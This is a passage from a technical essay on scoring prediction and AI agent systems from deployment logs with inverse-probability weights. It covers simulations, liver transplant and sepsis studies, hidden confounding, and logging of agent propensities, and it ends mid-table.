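The scaled Brier score is 100% for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than those of a null model, which predicts the average outcome rate for every case. That average has to be the one under the target policy (30% in the triage log), so the null model needs weights too. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so an evaluator can use it to compare two systems but not to find out what is wrong with either. An evaluator who wants to repair a system also needs the calibration curve.

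### Why the score survives a wrong prediction model

The system's predictions enter all these formulas as plain numbers that someone wrote down before the outcome. The derivation in the previous section goes through for any function $f$ of the outcome and the prediction:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A=a)}{\pi(L)}\,f(Y,p)\right] = \mathrm{E}\big[f(Y^a,p)\big].$$

The result does not require $p$ to be accurate. Boyer and colleagues prove it for general measures of error, including with repeated decisions, and for the calibration curve and the AUC. The AUC also requires that both failures and non-failures can occur among the cases that follow the policy, since otherwise there are no pairs of a failure and a non-failure to compare.

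Only the weight model, which describes the operators, has to be correct. An evaluator can therefore score a system whose workings are secret, or one that nobody designed to predict outcomes under the target policy. However, if the system learned from the records used to score it, the result will be too favourable, as in any forecasting test. Boyer and colleagues keep training and test data apart for this reason. And if operators saw the prediction before deciding, it belongs among the logged variables $L$. This matters for a system that can return different probabilities for identical inputs, because the inputs then don't determine what the operator saw.

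### A simulation with known answers

Real logs never contain the true score, so Keogh and van Geloven tested their estimators on simulated patients. Each patient has up to five visits and may start treatment at any of them. Patients who start treatment stay on it. The probability of starting rises with a health marker. It is 27% when the marker is 10, the average at the first visit, and 50% when the marker is 20. A higher marker raises the risk of the event, while treatment lowers both the marker and the risk. The marker therefore confounds the effect of treatment at every visit and is also affected by earlier treatment.

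In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers fitted a prediction model on one dataset and scored it on another with 3,000 patients. The model used only the marker from the first visit to predict the risk by time five under two policies, "never treat" and "always treat". Each run also included two "perfect" datasets that kept the same patients' starting values but had everyone follow one policy, so ordinary formulas gave the true score. About 53% of patients in the realistic data started treatment at some point. After censoring, an average of 1,122 events remained for scoring "never treat" and 534 for "always treat".

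The simulation had three main scenarios. In scenario 1 the model was correct. In scenario 2 the model came from a population with a higher underlying risk, so it predicted too many events. In scenario 3 the model was correct but received a noisy measurement of the marker. The assumptions behind the weights held throughout; the researchers broke them in separate scenarios. These are the average scores for "never treat":

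| Scenario | Method | OE ratio | c-index | AUC | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct model | Perfect data | 1.002 | 0.546 | 0.571 | 1.2% |
| | Weighted | 1.002 | 0.547 | 0.572 | 1.2% |
| | Subset | 1.145 | 0.578 | 0.629 | −3.0% |
| 2. Risk too high | Perfect data | 0.858 | 0.546 | 0.571 | −5.4% |
| | Weighted | 0.857 | 0.547 | 0.572 | −5.4% |
| | Subset | 0.973 | 0.578 | 0.629 | +1.9% |
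| 3. Noisy input | Perfect data | 1.008 | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.0% |
| | Weighted | 1.008 | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.0% |
| | Subset | 1.152 | 0.557 | 0.596 | −5.2% |

The weighted estimates match the true values almost exactly. The subset approach gets the model's usefulness backwards in the first two scenarios. It scores the correct model as worse than always predicting the average, and it makes the model that predicts too many events look useful and nearly calibrated, because the subset also contains too many events and the two errors largely cancel.

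The excess events come from the immortal time bias described in the previous section. Patients who have the event early can no longer start treatment, so they stay in the "never treat" subset, while many who remain well for longer start treatment and leave the subset.

The subset approach did much better under "always treat", where selection happened at the first visit, before any events. Its OE ratio matched the true value of 1.003 in scenario 1 and was 0.822 in scenario 2, where the true value was 0.809. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on the policy, and an evaluator who checked the subset approach on one policy could not rely on it for another.

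In scenario 3, the OE ratio stayed near 1, but the calibration curve showed that the predictions were too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. An AI system working from unreliable inputs could easily have this fault, and checking only the average prediction would not reveal it.

Keogh and van Geloven repeated all their simulations with events generated from a proportional hazards model with a much stronger treatment effect. The prediction model had the wrong mathematical form for these data, even in scenario 1, but the weighted estimates of its score were still accurate. In scenario 2, the true scaled Brier score for "never treat" was −29.0%, the weighted estimate was −29.2%, and the subset estimate was −4.6%.

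A score from a single run is much less precise than an average over 1,000 runs. For the correct model in the first version, the average gap between the weighted and true scaled Brier scores had a standard error of 0.033 percentage points. Multiplying by $\sqrt{1000}$ gives a standard deviation of about one point for a single run, while the true score was 1.2%. With a single log of 3,000 cases, an evaluator could not reliably distinguish this weak but correct model from a useless one.

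### Choosing between two models

A biased score does the most damage when it changes which system an organisation picks. Boyer and colleagues simulated this choice using a numerical outcome and a treatment that lowers it by 3. About half of the simulated people receive the treatment, depending on a variable $X$ that also affects the outcome. The aim is to predict the outcome if nobody were treated.

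They fitted two models. One ignored treatment and learned from everyone. The other gave each untreated person a weight, as a clone-censor-weight analysis does, so that it learned the outcome without treatment. They then scored both models on test data in two ways, using either all the observed outcomes or the weighted outcomes of untreated people. The figures are mean squared errors over 10,000 repetitions, and lower is better:

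| Model | Unweighted error | Weighted error | True error without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct form, ignores treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Correct form, targets no treatment | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong form, ignores treatment | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Wrong form, targets no treatment | 19.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The unweighted error is lower for the worse model in both pairs. The better model predicts outcomes without treatment almost perfectly, and its remaining error of 1.0 is random noise. But half of the test cases received treatment, so their outcomes are 3 lower than predicted. This adds $0.5 \times 3^2 = 4.5$ to the error, for a total of 5.5. The model that ignores treatment predicts values between the treated and untreated outcomes, which fit the mixture in the test data but don't match anyone's outcome under the policy.

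The models with the wrong form leave out the squared term in $X$ and make large errors, which the weighted score still measures correctly.

Boyer and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared two models of cardiovascular risk without statins, using data on 4,149 people. The ordinary model had the lower unweighted error (0.069 against 0.072), but the model built for the no-statin policy had the lower weighted error (0.099 against 0.109). The weighted errors differ by 0.010, which is about the size of their standard errors (0.009 and 0.013), so the real data supports the simulation only weakly.

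### Liver transplants

The largest application so far in this line of work concerns who should receive a donor liver. Keogh and van Geloven used records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list between January 2014 and April 2019. They built models to predict a person's three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list. The average predicted risk was 11.7% under the model that assumed a transplant now and 54.1% under the one that assumed no transplant now or later.

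The researchers made predictions at each transplant and every 90 days for everyone still waiting, then set aside 30% of these starting points for scoring. That left 49,966 starting points from 27,929 people. To score "no transplant", they ended each record at the transplant, if there was one. They based one set of weights on the chance of remaining without a transplant in each 30-day period, which they estimated from laboratory results, complications and other patient data. A second set accounted for people who left the list for other reasons, such as getting better. To score "transplant", they used the 7,146 starting points at which someone received a liver.

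| Measure | No transplant, weighted | No transplant, subset | Transplant, weighted | Transplant, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE ratio | 0.983 | 1.058 | 1.060 | 1.010 |
| c-index | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.561 | 0.587 |
| AUC at three years | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 0.46% |

The ranking measures barely differ between the two methods, but the scaled Brier scores are far apart. The "no transplant" model removes two thirds of the null model's error by one method and less than a fifth by the other. The application cannot show which is right, because nobody knows how the transplant recipients would have fared without a new liver. The subset approach also had no special weights for people who left the list because they had improved, so transplants may not explain the whole gap.

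There is reason to distrust the weighted Brier scores here. Suppose that true risk rises with predicted risk, as a sensible model requires. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the true risks of two random cases with the same predictions as the model gives them, and let $q$ be the average risk. Then

$$2\,\text{AUC} - 1 = \frac{\mathrm{E}|r-r'|}{2q(1-q)}, \qquad \text{best possible scaled Brier} = \frac{\mathrm{E}(r-r')^2}{2q(1-q)}.$$

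Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so squaring the difference cannot make it larger, and the scaled Brier score cannot exceed $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$. With the weighted AUCs, this limit is 56.2% for "no transplant" and 10.4% for "transplant". The weighted scaled Brier scores of 66.8% and 12.0% exceed these limits, while both subset scores are below them. An error in the null model's risk is one possible cause, since it would make any other model look better by comparison. Whatever the cause, the 66.8% is probably too high, and the true figure could be far from both estimates.

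Another weakness is that the development and scoring data were split randomly by starting point rather than by person. The published counts imply that at least 18,000 people contributed to both parts. With either method, this overlap may make the models look better than they are.

### Software and newer variants

The R package ipeval, documented in R-universe's *Interventional Prediction Evaluation* (2026), produces the OE ratio, calibration plots, AUC and both versions of the Brier score, but not the c-index. It handles single and repeated decisions and accepts a list of predicted probabilities, so the predictions can come from any source. It can also refit the weight model in every bootstrap sample.

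The package lets an evaluator fix the first few decisions and leave later ones to normal practice. This suits a system that forecasts what will happen if the operator follows its advice now and then carries on as usual. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of policy. It stops weighting for treatment when the prescribed period ends, but keeps weighting for ordinary loss to follow-up until the outcome is known. It estimates how treatment affects survival rather than scoring predictions. The method is doubly robust, so it tolerates errors in one of its two supporting models.

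Comparing systems also requires testing whether a difference in their scores could be due to chance. *Debiased machine learning for counterfactual survival functionals based on left-truncated right-censored data* (2024) derives the statistical theory for such tests on the Brier score when follow-up is incomplete, but its Brier score example doesn't involve an intervention.

All the real-data results above come from medical records, not from the log of a deployed AI system. Using ipeval on such a log requires one change, because ipeval takes a policy as a fixed sequence of actions and so cannot directly represent "follow whatever the system advises". The evaluator can recode each decision as 1 if the operator followed the recommendation and 0 if not, include the recommendation among the adjustment variables, and request the score for a sequence of ones.

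## No unmeasured confounding when people decide

Weights can only correct for differences between cases that the log records. Under the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, also called conditional exchangeability, that correction is enough. For a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, the assumption requires that for every kind of case $L$,

$$P(Y^a = 1 \mid L, \text{followed}) = P(Y^a = 1 \mid L, \text{overridden}).$$

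In the triage example, $a$ means closing a case without review. Among cases that look identical in the log, those that operators closed and those they sent to review must have been equally likely to fail if closed. The assumption allows operators to treat severe cases differently from mild ones if the log records severity. It also allows review to change outcomes, because both sides of the equation describe what happens after closure.

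An evaluator can calculate the left side from the log but not the right side, because nobody closed the overridden cases. So the evaluator can't use the log to test whether the two sides are equal.

Suppose the triage log did not record severity. It would show 640 closed cases, of which 114 (17.8%) failed, and 360 cases sent to review. Operators could have produced this log in two ways. They might have recognised the severe cases and sent most of them to review, as in the original example. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding would then be false, and closing every case would lead to a 30% failure rate. Or they might have chosen at random which cases to close, in which case the assumption would be true and the rate would be 17.8%.

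The weighting method always gives the second answer. With nothing to tell the cases apart, the weight model gives every case a 0.64 probability that operators follow the advice. Each closed case gets a weight of 1.56, and the 114 failures count as 178. A system that can't see severity should predict 0.30 for every case, which is correct on average. Here is how it compares with a system that wrongly predicts 0.178:

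| Prediction for every case | Estimated OE ratio | True OE ratio | Estimated Brier score | True Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.161 | 0.210 |
| 0.178 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.146 | 0.225 |

Both estimated scores make the worse system look better, and routine checks would not catch the mistake. The weights add up to 1,000, and 0.64 is the correct propensity given what the log contains. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 14.8% to 20.8%, which excludes the true value. With a hundred times as many records, the interval would run from 17.5% to 18.1%.

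### Which reasons for overriding matter

Let $U$ stand for whatever operators know that the log lacks. Among cases that look alike in the log, let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that operators follow the advice, and $m(U)$ the probability of failure if they do. The followed cases fail at a rate of $\mathrm{E}[\pi(U)\,m(U)]/\mathrm{E}[\pi(U)]$, while the whole group would fail at a rate of $\mathrm{E}[m(U)]$. The error in the estimate is therefore

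$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[\pi(U)\,m(U)]}{\mathrm{E}[\pi(U)]} - \mathrm{E}[m(U)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi(U),\,m(U)\big)}{\mathrm{E}[\pi(U)]}.$$

For hidden severity this is $(0.114 - 0.64 \times 0.30)/0.64 = -0.122$, the whole gap between 17.8% and 30%.

The error disappears if the hidden reason affects the decision but is unrelated to the outcome, as is often true of whims. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions research on juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges gave longer sentences after a university football team lost unexpectedly. The football result has nothing to do with the defendant, so a log can safely omit it.

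Workload can also affect decisions without causing confounding. In Allegheny County, staff on the child welfare hotline sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after the county introduced a risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, think this is because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. In a busy week, a family may go uninvestigated only because other calls have used up the capacity. But a security team may be busy because of an attack, and the alerts it handles in a hurry are then more dangerous than usual. An evaluator would need to know the workload in that case.

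The main threat to this assumption is that operators depart from advice for good reasons. If they override the cases most likely to go wrong, the covariance is negative, and the remaining cases make the system look safer than it is. An organisation might then let the system act alone and lose the human judgement that had kept the failure rate low. Mistaken hunches can cause the opposite error, for instance if operators hold back cases that only look alarming.

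### Leaving out a confounder on purpose

Simulations can show the size of the error because the researchers know the true score. In the simulations by Keogh and van Geloven, a health marker affected both treatment and risk at every visit. In scenario 5a, their weight model ignored the marker altogether. In scenario 5b, it used the marker from the first visit but none of the later measurements. The prediction model was the one from scenario 1, so the true OE ratio was close to 1. These are the average errors in the estimated ratio:

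| Scenario | Design | Never treat | Always treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5a. Marker ignored | Additive hazards | −0.032 | +0.034 |
| | Proportional hazards | −0.149 | +0.114 |
| 5b. First marker only | Additive hazards | −0.013 | 0.000 |
| | Proportional hazards | −0.108 | +0.001 |

Patients with a high marker tended to start treatment. Without the marker in the weights, the patients who counted towards "never treat" were too healthy and had too few events, while those who counted towards "always treat" were too ill and had too many. The first measurement of the marker was enough for "always treat" because only the first decision mattered under that policy. Keogh and van Geloven attribute the larger errors in the proportional hazards design to the stronger effects of treatment and of the marker. An error of 0.03 would rarely change a decision, but an error of 0.149 could. An evaluator with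 a real log would not know which size of error to expect.

In the proportional hazards design, adding part of the confounder to the weights brought the OE ratio closer to the truth but made the scaled Brier score less accurate. The true scaled Brier score for "never treat" was 4.3%. The average estimate was about 5.1% when the weights ignored the marker and about −0.7% when they used only the first measurement. The negative estimate made a useful model look worse than predicting the average risk for everyone, and its error was even larger than the subset approach's.

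Across all the scenarios in which Keogh and van Geloven broke an assumption, the weighted estimates still beat the subset approach in 90% of comparisons in the additive design and 81% in the other. Some of that advantage probably comes from censoring, which removes immortal time bias even when the weights are poor. A log with a single decision has no immortal time, so censoring doesn't provide this benefit there. In the triage example with hidden severity, the weighted and unweighted failure rates are identical.

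### Evidence that operators know more than the log

A software fault at the Allegheny hotline made it possible to test what operators know. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, but the fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the correct one. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared families whose displayed scores were similar but whose correct scores were not.

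Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, and only around 30% of the rest. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss calls that the tool marked as highest risk. They sent 66% of all such calls for investigation, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked that way. Outside this group, they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high.

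So the staff had information about risk that the displayed score didn't contain, and they acted on it. It is less clear how much of that information a log would have missed. Staff had heard the call, but they could also look up the county's administrative records, where the correct inputs were still available. An evaluator with a copy of those records could recompute the score and adjust for it. The study can't separate what staff learned from the records from what they heard on the phone. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and they leave open whether newer staff would do as well.

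Alur and colleagues studied emergency physicians who decided whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers paired patients with identical values on all nine and tested whether the physicians could still tell who needed hospital care. Their test randomly swaps the two decisions within each pair and counts the errors. If the physicians know nothing beyond the nine characteristics, the swapped decisions should match the outcomes as well as the real ones do.

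The sample of 3,617 patients yielded 1,000 pairs with identical recorded characteristics. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair can change the number of errors only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes, which happened in 44 pairs. In 42 of them, the physician had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission and discharged the other. If physicians' decisions reflected only the recorded characteristics, such a lopsided result would almost never arise by chance.

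The same physicians were less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an outcome that justified admission, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was correct 60% of the time and missed almost as few serious cases. An organisation therefore cannot dismiss hidden confounding because its system outperforms its operators, since operators can make more mistakes overall and still have information the system lacks.

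The test by Alur and colleagues closely resembles a test of no unmeasured confounding. It checks whether decisions and observed outcomes are independent among patients who look alike. Observed outcomes can stand in for potential outcomes only if the decision doesn't affect them, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they don't deal with decisions that do. Their setting nearly meets this condition because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, and patients sent home by mistake often came back. But doctors can give urgent treatment more readily to someone already in hospital, so part of the apparent skill could be an effect of admission. The test can't be used on an ordinary deployment log, where the operator's action is supposed to change the outcome.

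Evidence about judges is more indirect. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider it likely that judges rely on private information when they release defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of accidental errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh by mistake, which suggests that they considered the case as well as the recommendation.

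Some patterns in overrides have little to do with judges' insight. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black. Such overrides can still confound a score. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, race affects both the override and the recorded outcome, and the connection would not be visible in a log that omits race.

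People other than the operator may also have private information. Rambachan and colleagues note that a loan goes ahead only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts the terms. Applicants know things about their finances that aren't in the bank's log, so even a complete record of the bank's reasoning would not guarantee a fair score.

### Sepsis treatment policies

Researchers who score treatment policies on hospital records face the same difficulty. They usually estimate average outcomes rather than the accuracy of predictions, but their weights rely on the same assumption. An early example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which recommended doses of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure in intensive care. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for critical care doctors, the AI Clinician's developers concluded from past records that the system's choices were better on average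 than the clinicians'.

A later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined treatment for septic shock, in which an infection leads to dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers used records from 3,608 patients to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin, then evaluated the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while their doctors had started it in 31%. After weighting for the logged variables, the researchers found that patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

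The records left out much of what doctors know. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the source of the infection, the time taken to control it, and the laboratory results that identify the microbe. The Bottom Line lists heart ultrasound findings and capillary refill time, a quick bedside check of blood flow, as also missing. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add the choice of antibiotics to the list.

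These gaps could bias the result in either direction. If doctors save vasopressin for patients who look worst, a rule that gives it to almost everyone will appear less helpful than it is. The rule will appear more helpful than it is if doctors withhold the drug from patients they expect to die regardless, or if teams that start vasopressin promptly are also quick with antibiotics. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes a related problem. Patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often, which Rimawi attributes to how ill they were by then and not to the timing itself. Kalimouttou and colleagues had both measurements, so the remaining concern is signs of illness they didn't have.

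Murray and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran several checks. One was the E-value, which was 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and death by a ratio of at least 1.46 to explain the result away. They conclude that relatively small unobserved differences could influence the results.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with an outcome that vasopressin shouldn't affect, whether a death fell in an odd or even block of time. The Bottom Line reports that checks of this kind produced no false positives. But hidden severity would increase deaths in odd and even blocks alike, so this check would probably produce no false positive even if the confounding were strong. Another check used a rule that starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock for every patient. This check is more relevant because doctors' unlogged impressions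 affect which patients fit the rule. But starting the drug at two hours might help or harm patients, so it's hard to say what result an unconfounded analysis should give.

The Bottom Line suggests that reinforcement learning, the technique behind the rule, can avoid confounding better than an ordinary observational study because it more flexibly combines measurements that change over time. That flexibility may help with recorded measurements, but it can't account for an ultrasound finding that nobody entered.

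Murray and colleagues cite pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). They consider the benefit in the 2025 study larger than one would expect. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio exaggerates the change in risk when deaths are common. About 41% of the patients in the other hospitals died, and at that rate an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.88, just inside the trials' interval.

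The best defence of the study is that vasopressin may help only some patients, or only if they get it early. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a trial of 778 patients that found no overall survival benefit. Among the less severely ill, however, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those who did not receive it. This makes a benefit from earlier treatment plausible, but the subgroup result was borderline. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

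*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes another trial, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, that addresses the timing more directly. At any given time, each hospital recommends starting vasopressin either at a low dose of the other drugs or at a dose four times higher, and chance determines the order. A doctor's impression of a patient therefore can't influence which recommendation applies. Doctors may still depart from it, so the trial gives an unconfounded comparison of the two recommendations but not of the treatments that patients actually receive. It also doesn't test the learned rule. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework*, note that the assumption holds automatically in randomised experiments, where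 the designers fix in advance how treatments are assigned.

### Whether richer logs solve the problem

Murray and colleagues recommend that such models include recent trends, earlier treatment and important confounders such as timely antibiotics. Collecting more data helps if the operators' information already exists in some database, as much of it did in Allegheny. But an evaluator can't tell from the log whether it records enough of that information. If the estimated score changes a lot with each new variable, the evaluator has reason to suspect that others are missing. A stable score is weaker evidence that none are missing, because the variables collected so far may all fail to capture the same confounder.

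Asking operators to explain their overrides doesn't solve the problem either. If they record a reason only when they override, there are no followed cases with the same reason to compare with the overrides. The weight model needs information that operators would have recorded whichever way they decided. For the same reason, it shouldn't use anything that happened after the decision, such as what a reviewer found.

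Adding a variable can even create an error. Suppose a security team has trainees and experienced analysts, and its alerts concern either ordinary machines or machines with sensitive data. Experienced analysts follow the advice to close an alert 80% of the time, and trainees 40%, on both kinds of machine. Closing fails for 10% of ordinary machines and 50% of sensitive ones.

| Analyst | Machine | Cases | Followed | Failures among followed |
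|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Ordinary | 250 | 200 | 20 |
| Experienced | Sensitive | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| Trainee | Ordinary | 250 | 100 | 10 |
| Trainee | Sensitive | 250 | 100 | 50 |

If the log records neither the analyst nor the machine, the estimate is still correct. Of the 600 followed cases, 180 (30%) failed, and 30% would also fail if analysts closed every case. Suppose the ticketing software copies in a supervisor whenever a trainee is on duty or the machine is sensitive, and the log records only that a supervisor was copied in. This variable is set before the decision and predicts both the decision and the outcome, so it looks worth including.

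Including the supervisor's presence in the weights raises the estimate to 32.5%. Analysts closed 200 of the 250 cases that had no supervisor, and 20 of those failed, which the weights scale up to 25 failures. They closed 400 of the 750 cases that had a supervisor, and 160 of those failed, which the weights scale up to 300. The error arises because an experienced analyst's case has a supervisor only if the machine is sensitive. Experienced analysts close more cases, so sensitive machines make up 75% of the closed cases with a supervisor but 67% of all cases with one. Epidemiologists call the supervisor's presence a collider, meaning a variable with two separate causes. Logging which analyst was on duty would remove the error.

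Adjusting for a variable that predicts overrides but not outcomes can also increase bias if a confounder is still missing. In the triage log with hidden severity, suppose that half of the cases arrive on each of two shifts. One shift follows the advice in 5% of severe cases and 85% of mild ones, and the other in 45% and 95%. The average rates are the same as before, so the unadjusted estimate is still 17.8%. Adjusting for the shift moves it to 16.9%, further from the true 30%, because the adjustment removes harmless variation between shifts and gives more influence to the shift that overrides the advice in almost every severe case.

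The evaluator therefore has to choose variables based on how operators made their decisions, not just include everything that improves the weight model's predictions. An organisation can make this easier by arranging, before deployment, for operators to rate the danger of every case before they see the advice. The log will then contain their judgement for both followed and overridden cases, although it will still omit anything they notice later or can't express in a rating.

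## No unmeasured confounding when a learned agent decides

Some organisations leave each decision to a learned agent, such as a language model that can use software tools. Like a person, the agent may act on information that the log lacks. But if the agent picks its action at random with known probabilities, and the log records the chosen action's probability at the time of the decision, an evaluator can correct for the missing information.

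Suppose such an agent replaces the human operators in the triage example. It sees severity and closes severe cases with probability 0.25 and mild ones with probability 0.9. The log omits severity but stores the probability next to each decision. Of the 114 failures, 60 have a stored value of 0.25 and 54 have 0.9. Weighting each failure by the inverse of its stored value gives 300 failures and the correct rate of 30%, the same result as if the log had recorded severity. An evaluator who ignored the stored values and fitted a weight model without severity would get 17.8% again.

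Stored values also correct the ranking of the two systems from the previous section, so the one that correctly predicts 0.30 for every case gets a better Brier score than the one that predicts 0.178.

### Why the stored probability is enough

Let $Z$ be everything that influenced the agent's choice, whether or not anyone logged it, and let $e = P(A = a \mid Z)$ be the stored probability. The agent makes its draw with fresh randomness, so once $Z$ is fixed, the draw has no connection to the potential outcome $Y^a$ or to the system's prediction $p$. Averaging over all the inputs that lead to the same stored value gives

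$$P(A=a \mid Y^a, p, e) = \mathrm{E}\big[P(A=a \mid Z, Y^a, p) \,\big|\, Y^a, p, e\big] = \mathrm{E}[e \mid Y^a, p, e] = e.$$

So among cases with the same stored probability, those the agent closed and those it didn't would have fared alike. The weights then cancel as in the earlier derivation, with $e$ in place of $\pi(L)$, so the log can omit $Z$.

The equation above is a version of Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 propensity score theorem. By this theorem, an action that is unconfounded given a full set of variables is also unconfounded given the propensity alone. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) restates the theorem.

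*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of online advertising, uses a medical trial to explain the idea. If an independent roll of the dice is the only cause of a patient's treatment, no common cause, known or unknown, can explain a link between treatment and outcome.

When a case involves several decisions, the evaluator multiplies the stored probabilities. For this to work, each random draw must be independent of the others and of the case. Taufiq describes no unmeasured confounding in sequential decisions as the condition that each action depends only on recorded information and on separate randomness, such as a coin toss. Storing the probabilities removes the need to record the information, but the randomness must still be separate. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a precaution in Microsoft's Decision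 Service, which randomises choices such as which news story to show. The software builds each random number from a code for the event and a code for the application, so that two applications don't make correlated draws. If a triage agent and a later repair agent shared a random number, the alerts that the triage agent closed would also tend to get a particular kind of repair.

When the agent is a language model, the weight should use the total probability that it closes the alert, summed over all the wordings it could use to do so. The likelihood of any one wording is only part of that sum, and *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models from logs, notes that it can be vanishingly small for a long output. An organisation can avoid summing over wordings by making the agent choose from a short list of actions.

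Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. The probability of closing given that reasoning is a valid propensity, but it may be almost 0 or 1 because the agent has already reached a decision in its reasoning. If an agent always takes its most likely action, the probability is exactly 0 or 1, which violates positivity.

### Inputs missing from the log

If the log contains no probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them from the logged inputs, and any missing input can be a confounder. A security agent might keep a note in its memory that the last alert from a certain server was a real attack. The server's history then makes the agent less likely to close the next alert and makes closing it more dangerous. If the log omits the note, the evaluator would treat this alert like any other. Documents the agent retrieves can have the same effect, such as a report of a recent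 break-in at a customer's office.

Another possible confounder is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each task. If managers add a warning to it during a wave of attacks, the attacks both make the agent more cautious and cause more failures. A prompt change in a scheduled software update is less worrying, because the schedule does not depend on how dangerous the alerts are.

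A log may also store a reference to an input instead of the input itself. Agarwal and colleagues and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) both warn about logs that reference a database entry which another process later updates. The evaluator then fits the weights to values that the agent never saw. Logging only a reference to an agent's memory file could easily cause this error if the agent keeps rewriting the file.

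More complete logs are technically possible. The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records the system prompt, the full context before every call to the model, every tool call, and every time a memory is selected or modified. But it does this for experiments in temporary workspaces, and a company that handles customers' private messages may be unwilling to keep such detailed records.

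*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do and lists a unified format for such records as an open challenge. It also distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from information that influences it. For instance, a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. Only influence matters for weighting, so a log that keeps only the sources an agent cited may omit the confounder.

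### Routing between models

Many services use a router, a program that assigns each request to one of several models. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that if a router sends harder requests to a larger model, that model may look worse in the log only because its requests were harder. They consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for this.

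In a triage log, a case's severity affects both its outcome and which model version handles it, and the version affects the action. Suppose the router sends severe cases to a cautious version that closes 25% of them, and mild cases to a faster version that closes 90%. The version is logged, but severity isn't. Fitting a separate propensity for each version gives 0.25 and 0.9, and the estimate is 30% again. This works because the unlogged information the router uses affects the action only through the choice of version. If the versions also use unlogged inputs, adjusting for the version isn't enough.

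A log may record the wrong model version. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* notes that the model name a customer requests from a provider may not refer to a stable underlying model, so its framework records both the requested name and the name the provider reports.

When the choice of model is the action under study, knowing the version doesn't help, because the relevant probability is that of the router or user choosing that model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and rates the summary highly. The reader's taste affects both the choice and the rating, and no software stored the probability that this reader would choose that model.

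### Filters and people who act after the draw

A stored probability describes the action the agent drew. If a filter or a person can change that action before it takes effect, the probability may no longer match the action taken.

Suppose another triage agent can't see severity and proposes closing each case with probability 0.8. A human supervisor checks the proposals, recognises the severe cases, and sends half of them to review instead. Reviewers catch every problem.

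| | Severe | Mild | All |
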